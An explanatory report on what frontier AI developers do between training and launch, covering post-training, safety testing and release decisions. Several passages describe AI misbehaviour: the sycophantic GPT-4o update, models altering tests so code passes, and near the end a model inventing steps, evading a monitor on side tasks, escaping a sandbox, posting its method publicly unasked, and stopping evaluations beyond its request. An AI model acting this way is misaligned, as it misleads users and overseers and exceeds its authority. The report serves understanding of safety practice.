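# What Happens Between Finishing a Frontier AI Model and Launching It

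## What happens between the end of training and launch

A frontier language model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Weeks or months usually pass between the end of its main training run and its launch. During this time, the developer trains the model further, tests it, lets outsiders test it, works out how to run it for many customers, and prepares the product and the paperwork. The length of the wait matters for ordinary business reasons, and it also comes up in arguments about AI safety because a developer can point to a long wait as a sign of care.

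Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, collects feedback on its outputs from people or other models, and applies reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When a developer announces that a model has "finished training", it usually means that pretraining has ended, which misleads many people because post-training is also training.

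A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Developers save many checkpoints, so testers can examine one while training continues.

Access to the model widens in steps as well. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before any public release or without one. Trusted access is release to a limited set of vetted organisations or users, often with fewer restrictions than the public version has. General availability comes when any customer in a served region can use the model. The pre-release interval runs from the end of pretraining to general availability, and six kinds of work fill it:

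- Post-training makes the model follow instructions and behave acceptably, and it ends when the developer picks a checkpoint that it proposes to launch.
- The developer's safety staff test checkpoints for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they build safeguards such as trained refusals and filters that block requests.
- Outside experts, and sometimes government institutes, run their own tests before the public gets the model.
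- Engineers make the model fast and cheap enough to serve, and secure enough computing capacity to run it.
- Product teams build the app features, developer tools and prices around the model and choose a day for the launch.
- Lawyers check the launch against the law, while other staff write the documents that have to come out with the model.

Some of this work has to wait for other work, but much of it can overlap. That overlap makes the interval hard for outsiders to interpret.

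### The case of GPT-4

GPT-4 is an old model, and the interval between training and launch has changed since, but it is still a good example because OpenAI disclosed when training ended. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model "finished training in August of 2022". OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023, the date of a blog post in which Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted the announcement. The interval was therefore 28 to 32 weeks, or about seven months, depending on the day in August when training ended.

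OpenAI has given both six and eight months as the time it spent on alignment and safety work before launching GPT-4. Its launch post claimed "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", and its product page (OpenAI, 2023) also gave six months for making the model safer and more aligned. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released on launch day, gave eight months for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". Later versions changed the eight to six and added a footnote saying that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, had begun before those six months.

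Eight full months before the launch would be the middle of July, when pretraining had not ended. So the larger figure is correct only if it includes tests on checkpoints from the pretraining run, or if someone counted every calendar month from August to March. The discrepancy probably just reflects different ways of counting. The system card has a fair amount on what the company did in those months, which is more useful to know.

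In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. In each round, testers looked for failures in one version, and OpenAI then changed the model or the systems around it. Meanwhile, staff built automatic tests that measured how often a checkpoint produced hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with illegal acts, so that they could compare checkpoints quickly.

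Post-training went on during the same months. Human trainers wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them. The trainers also ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and then used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The company also added a rule-based reward. It gave a copy of GPT-4 a response, a written rubric, and usually the prompt, and the copy classified the response as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI could then reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

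An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. The launched version listed places to buy them, which OpenAI presented as an improvement. In the same round of work, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a request for help with making a bomb. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Human raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version.

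Some of the material for this training did not exist in August. OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, and ChatGPT only came out in late November 2022, more than halfway through the interval's first six months, even counting from the end of August.

Other work took place around the training. OpenAI built classifiers, smaller programs that sort content into categories, and added them to its monitoring for misuse. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective. The group did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI's support, sales, content moderation and programming staff were already using GPT-4. On 10 March 2023, four days before the launch, OpenAI ran an internal adversarial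 test on the version it was about to release.

On 14 March, the model became generally available only to paying ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI capped their use and expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Developers who wanted to build on the model had to join a waitlist, and only one partner could try image inputs.

### Held back, or not ready?

One reading of these seven months is that OpenAI had a finished model in August 2022 and withheld it from the public for safety. OpenAI encouraged this reading. *Our approach to AI safety* (OpenAI, 2023), published three weeks after the launch, says the company "waited over 6 months to deploy GPT-4" in order to understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote that after developing GPT-4 the company spent more than six months "evaluating,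 testing, and improving the system".

The system card supports this reading more specifically. OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up the race between developers and lower safety standards, and this was one reason it spent months on safety work. It also recruited forecasters to estimate how different launch plans would affect the race, and they predicted that a further delay of six months would help. OpenAI launched without that delay, but it had considered delay as a safety measure in its own right. It also had a version called GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, and which a less careful company might have sold.

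The other reading is that in August OpenAI had a pretrained model that still needed ordinary post-training. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, told *Fortune* that OpenAI spent about six months after pretraining fine-tuning the model to make it safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that the pretrained model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". The outside experts also had trouble with it, which is partly why OpenAI built its system card around the fine-tuned versions. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have had to do much of this work before it had a product to sell.

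The unfinished-model reading fits more of the evidence. OpenAI was still adding data from a product it had launched in November, and the model was still gaining abilities after the Alignment Research Center had seen it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI waited because the model needed improvement, since a company waiting for safety reasons would also be unlikely to leave the model alone. The date on which OpenAI first had a version good enough to sell would settle the matter, but the company didn't give it in any of these documents. OpenAI may not have a clear answer either, because the training that taught GPT-4 to refuse the bomb request also taught it to answer the one about cigarettes, and it would be odd to count half of that as safety work and half as product work.

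### Which task sets the date

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of dependent tasks whose total length sets the earliest possible launch date. A task on that path is a binding constraint, so finishing it sooner would bring the launch forward. If any other task finishes sooner, its results just go unused for longer.

In one hypothetical schedule, post-training ends in week 8. The final safety tests need the finished model, so they run from week 8 to week 10. Staff then write up the results in the launch documents, finishing in week 11. Throughout this time, engineers also work on the cost and speed of serving the model. They finish in week 12, and the model launches that week.

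Suppose the company now halves the safety tests. They end in week 9 and the documents are ready in week 10, but the launch is still in week 12 because the engineers need until then. The company has lost a week of testing for no benefit, when it could have added a week without delaying the launch.

Now suppose that serving work ends in week 9. The longest chain of tasks then runs through post-training, tests and documents, and the launch is in week 11. In this schedule, every day the company saves on tests brings the launch forward by a day.

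| Serving work ends | Length of final tests | Documents ready | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 12 | 2 weeks | Week 11 | Week 12 |
| Week 12 | 1 week | Week 10 | Week 12 |
| Week 9 | 2 weeks | Week 11 | Week 11 |
| Week 9 | 1 week | Week 10 | Week 10 |

The launch falls in week 8 + T + 1 or week S, whichever is later, where T is the length of the tests in weeks and S is the week in which serving work ends. The safety team does the same two weeks of work in the first and third rows, but that work delays the launch only in the third, because serving work ends earlier there.

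The table assumes that the model passes its tests. Suppose instead that the tests reveal a serious fault in week 10, and that serving work ends in week 12. Fixing the fault takes two weeks of further training, repeating the tests takes two more, and the documents take one. Safety work has now delayed the launch by three weeks, to week 15, even though the original schedule left the tests a week to spare. A test's results can therefore delay a launch even when the time planned for the test would not have.

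The hours spent on safety do not show that safety work delayed the launch. More than 50 experts probed GPT-4 over several months, but OpenAI was training the model during the same months, so most of the red-teaming may have added no days. The internal test of 10 March is more likely to have caused a delay because it came so late, though the time between that test and the launch could account for four days at most. Findings that required more training could have delayed the launch much longer, and OpenAI did retrain GPT-4 in response to what its experts found. To know whether this moved the launch, one would need to know what else was unfinished at the time. The same information is missing in later disputes about safety delays.

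## Post-training rounds and the choice of a release candidate

Post-training usually produces a series of versions, each trained partly to fix problems in the one before. Eventually the developer stops and proposes one version, the release candidate, for launch. It launches unless testing reveals a reason to hold it back. Meta's accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 describe this process in unusual detail. The methods have changed since, but the basic cycle is still recognisable.

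### How Meta trained Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a chat model that Meta developed over several months, in five main versions. Meta called them RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. It had millions of examples from outside datasets but got better results from a much smaller set written by annotators it had hired, and it stopped after collecting 27,540 of these. When staff compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, the model's were often about as good, so Meta had the annotators compare answers instead of writing them.

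For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, picked the better one and marked how much better it was. Some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged safety, under separate instructions. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches and eventually numbered more than 1.4 million.

Meta used annotators' choices between pairs of answers to train reward models. For each pair, training reduces −log σ(a − b), where a is the reward model's score for the chosen answer, b is its score for the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This quantity falls from 0.69 when the scores are equal to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, so training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes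 conflict. The safety model agreed with annotators on 94% of the pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of the pairs they had rated as nearly equal.

Meta then trained the chat model against these scores. Up to RLHF-V4, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. After that it added an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the model repeatedly as it writes new answers. In slightly simplified notation, PPO tries to raise the average of this reward:

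R(g | p) = S(g | p) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here p is a prompt, g is the model's answer, and R is the final reward. S is the rescaled score from the reward models. It comes from the safety model if staff had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score is below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the same model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the logarithm of how much likelier an answer is under π than under π₀, averaged over the answers that π would give, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Meta used 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones.

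Suppose one way of answering scores 1.0 with a drift of 10, and another scores 1.2 with a drift of 40. With β at 0.01, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, so training favours the first. Lowering β to 0.005 changes the rewards to 0.95 and 1.0, so training favours the second. Meta found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the reward model with answers that people rate poorly.

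To check whether the new version was better, Meta first looked at scores from its latest reward model, which cost less than human evaluation, and kept human evaluation for major versions. A model trained to score well on a reward model tends to do so, so Meta also had GPT-4 compare Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's. Llama 2 won more than 60% of the time, a smaller margin than under the reward model. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so the two models were about equal.

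Testing also showed that RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from RLHF-V2, and some of its abilities had weakened. Meta trained later versions on the best answers from all the earlier ones, which fixed the problem.

A reward model also becomes less accurate as the chat model's answers change, so Meta collected new comparisons from the latest version before training the next one. The rounds therefore had to run largely in sequence. A PPO reinforcement learning run on the largest model took only 18 to 37 hours (200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each), so most of the several months must have gone to other work, probably collecting comparisons, running experiments and testing the results.

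*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 went through six rounds, with new examples and comparisons in each. Meta replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO needed less computing power and worked better. Meta still used a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers for each prompt.

Some of the repairs in these rounds were to the data. Early batches had too many emojis and apologies, so Meta cut them back. Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade the coding examples and kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores then fell because this filter had removed too many hard problems, so Meta revised some of the hardest answers until they passed.

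### Tasks that a program can grade

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Meta generated about a million coding dialogues for Llama 3 by having the model write a solution, running tests on it, and sending any errors back to the model for another try. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own unchecked output had not helped, and sometimes made it worse.

Developers now use automatic checks directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained partly this way, on tasks such as mathematics, code and following precise instructions. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is well below the frontier, but its developers published how long each stage took.

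The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with about 47 days spent on pretraining and nine on post-training. Supervised fine-tuning took about two days, including about 12 hours to evaluate and merge the results. DPO needed about 18 hours of computing but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which was lost to similar problems. The team ran each stage several times with different settings because it couldn't tell in advance which would work best.

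Nine days is too short an estimate for a frontier model, partly because frontier models are larger. The figure also excludes the team's earlier research on smaller models, where it worked out its recipe, and much of the work of preparing data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources that went into the Olmo 3 family, counts about 4.9 million chip-hours spent generating and filtering training data on a separate supercomputer. It also found that most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating the model's answers, and much less on updating the model, so training on long tasks is slow even when grading is instant.

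After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra training lasted more than twice as long as all the post-training before the first release, and the model was still improving. Post-training therefore has no obvious end, and developers stop when the model is good enough or when they want to launch.

Newer models combine training on several kinds of task, which brings back the problem of Llama 2's rhymes on a larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for a Chinese model, describes several stages of reinforcement learning with different goals and warns that later stages can gradually damage what the model learned in earlier ones. To repair this, the developers added a final stage of on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and training moves its word choices closer to those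 of a teacher. The teacher for each kind of task is a checkpoint saved at the end of an earlier stage.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the method to combine models. For DeepSeek-V4, it trained a separate expert model for each field and then distilled the experts into one model. DeepSeek can train the experts in parallel, which should save time, but it can't merge them until the last one is finished. Meta uses the method too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that having the model learn from the larger Muse Spark, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, consistently improved the reinforcement learning results.

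### Comparing the candidates

Post-training rounds leave a developer with several plausible models. One may be better at code and another at conversation, though they are about equally good overall. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company compared candidates for ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. These take little enough compute to run on many checkpoints, but they only measure what someone thought to include. OpenAI's experts therefore also spent a lot of time talking to each candidate, in what the company called "vibe checks". A candidate also had to pass safety evaluations. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new model while others kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences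 and how much people used each version.

Developers can also test candidates on members of the public. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer can enter an unreleased model under a false name. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model, and then reports the result privately. Developers may enter several variants at once, so the trial need not add much time.

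These trials became controversial in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. Meta had entered a version of its Maverick model in the arena that was tuned for conversation. It labelled this version "Experimental" but did not explain that the scores didn't apply to the model people could download, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta replied that it tests many versions. The arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the arena, where it ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) checked on 12 April. The rank exaggerates the gap a little, since many models had nearly equal scores.

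Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that before the launch Meta had privately tested 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March.

The researchers objected to publishing only the best score. Every score depends partly on which people happened to vote, so the highest of 27 scores is likely to be a lucky one. They tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also entered two different final candidates for another model. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

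In its reply, Arena did not dispute the number of Meta variants. It argued that any developer could test as many as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also argued that the benefit was small, estimating that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which new votes after the launch gradually remove. The error ranges of the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

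Arena is right about the overlap, but someone who picks the best score benefits from chance. The size of that benefit is much less certain than the count of Meta's variants. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Several of the researchers, as they acknowledge, work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

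In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena's operators also defended the practice itself, arguing that if testing helps developers build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair point about choosing a candidate, as long as people prefer answers that are good for them. A model OpenAI launched in the same month showed how choosing a model by what people prefer can go wrong.

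### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked good on its own. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

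The update did well in the offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy specifically, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly dealt with people trying to misuse the model.

Some of the expert testers did say the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good numbers and launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

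The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and the test included those ratings among its measures. A model that had learned to flatter people into approving would therefore have scored better. Meta had faced a similar problem when it used its own reward model to evaluate Llama 2, so it brought in GPT-4 and human raters as well. OpenAI's expert testers came closest to providing that kind of separate check, but the company overruled them.

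By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch in an optional "alpha" phase. These changes could delay launches, because an alpha phase takes time and a tester's doubts can now send a candidate back for more training.

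### Why post-training is hard to classify

After this episode, OpenAI counted personality problems among the safety risks that could stop a launch. It had previously treated personality mainly as a question of product quality. In April, the company could have called two extra weeks spent making GPT-4o less flattering product work, but a month later the same work would have counted as safety work.

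Training doesn't separate safety from helpfulness either, as with GPT-4's bomb and cigarette requests. Llama 2's reward combines a safety score and a helpfulness score into a single number, and one training run raises both.

Persistence is even harder to classify. When Llama 3's code failed a test during data generation, the model could fix the code or change the test so that the code passed. Meta allowed both and kept only the dialogues that ended with every check passed. This was reasonable, because the model had written the tests and some of them were probably wrong. But a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug wants it to keep trying after a failure, and would be alarmed to find that it had rewritten the tests instead. Training on tasks like these could teach either habit, depending on what the grader accepts, so a developer that tightens the grader makes the model both more honest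 and more useful.

Some of the inputs can be separated. For instance, Meta could count its safety comparisons and add up their cost, but as with GPT-4's six months, that wouldn't show how many days the comparisons added.

Safety testing does lengthen the schedule in one way, because the model keeps changing while it is being tested, and a result applies only to the checkpoint that the testers had. Llama 2 got worse at rhyming between versions, and a later model could likewise stop refusing some requests, or gain a dangerous ability that it didn't have when it was tested. In the GPT-4o update, changes that had passed separately caused problems when combined. Every new candidate therefore puts the earlier results in some doubt, including those of outside evaluators who had only an early checkpoint.

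A developer can deal with this by repeating all the tests on the final candidate, which is safest but adds the most time. It can repeat only the quick tests and argue that the model hasn't changed enough to affect the results of the others. Or it can freeze the candidate early and give up any gains from further training. A team like Olmo's, whose model was still improving three weeks after release, would launch a worse model as a result.

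## Safety testing inside the developer and the decision to release

Safety staff start testing during post-training. Their main tools are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. Someone then has to approve the launch.

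### From automated tests to human trials

The developer first chooses which risks to test for, which it can do before it has a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The harms it covers are severe, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI thinks monitoring after launch is often a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand, so manipulation probably adds little to the time before launch.

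Automated tests come next. Anthropic ran many of them on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where the company had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. Another test came from Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies. The model had two hours of tool use to study some measurements and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic ran the test eight times. Runs like these can happen at the same time, so a full set probably takes hours or a few days.

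A low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous knowledge, so Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. In its biological tests, the company gives the model search and other tools, rewrites prompts after studying failures, and reports the highest score from any version.

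A model's test results also depend on the software around it. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code, the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard setup and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work, a threshold the model passed only with the experimental setup. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

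Some tests require human subjects. An uplift trial, for example, measures how much a model improves what people can do by comparing its users with people who have only the internet or an older model. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They could spend up to 16 hours on it over three days. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

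The three days cover only the participants' work. Anthropic also had to find qualified people, brief them and grade the protocols, which probably takes weeks altogether.

Because human studies are slow, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. It then compared automated test scores to check that this checkpoint's dangerous abilities were similar to the released model's. The human studies therefore don't have to delay the launch, but Anthropic is relying on the automated tests to detect any important later changes. One weakness the experts noticed was that the model elaborated on flawed plans without challenging them. If a later checkpoint had become better at challenging such plans, its automated test scores might have barely changed.

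Developers rarely publish how long each step takes, so several of the times below are estimates.

| Step | Time | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks and thresholds | Mostly done in advance | None |
| Automated tests | Hours to days | Many checkpoints, then the final one |
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Days for participants, weeks in all | Often an earlier checkpoint |
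| Comparing results with thresholds | Days for a first judgement, weeks for a firmer one | Several, with a check on the final one |
| Building safeguards | Weeks to months | Filters can start early, but trained refusals are part of the model |
| Testing safeguards | Days to weeks | The final one, with its safeguards on |
| Finishing the risk case and signing off | Days, if staff draft early | The final one |

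### Comparing the results with thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

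More than a dozen experts worked through scenarios with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. If a third of the experts, and at least three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign that the model might have reached CB-2. None did. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic found CB-1 harder to judge but still applied strong safeguards for that level.

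A developer with good safeguards ready saves time because it doesn't need to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may analyse the threshold in less detail in such cases.

OpenAI has a similar policy for unclear results. Its automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the higher of its two thresholds, in Astra, a model it was preparing to launch. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, but it had already tightened its controls in August.

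Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also has more than one level of concern. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google had added "tracked" tiers below the critical ones in its framework, which let it respond before a model reaches a red line. Google announced its frontier model Argon on 30 September. The chemical and biological part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling, assessments against both kinds of level, outside testing, and a check for whether the model recognised tests or underperformed on purpose. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of the thresholds.

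Ruling out dangerous abilities is getting harder because models now do too well on many of the tests. Mythos Preview beat the top human scores on every task in a set that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models couldn't greatly accelerate AI research, so the set no longer works for that purpose. Anthropic had to rely more on performance trends, which it calls highly noisy, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. Late in its testing, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Interpreting test results probably takes longer than it used to, even though running the tests may take less time.

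### Who signs off

At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues. The Responsible Scaling Officer then has the final say on how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Earlier versions set out the protections a model needed once it crossed each threshold. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the new version puts more weight on arguing that the overall risk is acceptable, given the protections in place.

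At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the "High" threshold is deployed. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to launch it. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May, mainly to meet legal requirements, and confirmed in it that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The governance framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might stop holding.

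People can disagree about what these rules require once a model crosses a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had failed to add the protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that this level required. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts this dispute over the wording of a policy that OpenAI itself wrote, interprets and enforces.

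The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risk and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Google's model card for Argon reports that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that thezvi did not find reassuring. The phrase doesn't specify what the thresholds were or who judged that Argon had met them.

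The people who approve a release need a written case to judge. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds its misalignment case from eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers who disagree can identify the specific claim they dispute. Staff can also reuse most of such a case and revise the parts that a new model affects, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

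A developer can start giving outsiders access to a model before it publicly explains its approach to safety. Google began giving Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners at the end of September, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety on 13 October.

A developer may think a model too dangerous for general release even if it meets every requirement of the developer's safety framework. This happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in testing could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided to give it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, and its official conclusion was that catastrophic risk remained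 low. One worry is that a company with less cautious leaders could have launched the model without breaking its own policy.

### The 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks by the time the company's partners got it. With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a checkpoint was ready. Staff could then run it as an agent, with tools and access to the company's systems. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that Anthropic feared it might do damage inside those systems, so the company introduced a 24-hour review before allowing internal use.

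During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and the company kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They used an automated auditor to test the model in many scenarios, sometimes suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents to see how the model would respond. They also looked for signs that it was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

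The model refused to help with the theft, even under pressure. The review found no sign of consistent hidden goals, but the model sometimes made up steps it had not carried out. It was also better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. Research leaders read the team's recommendation and allowed internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges that the review caught none of the model's most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked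 it to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful.

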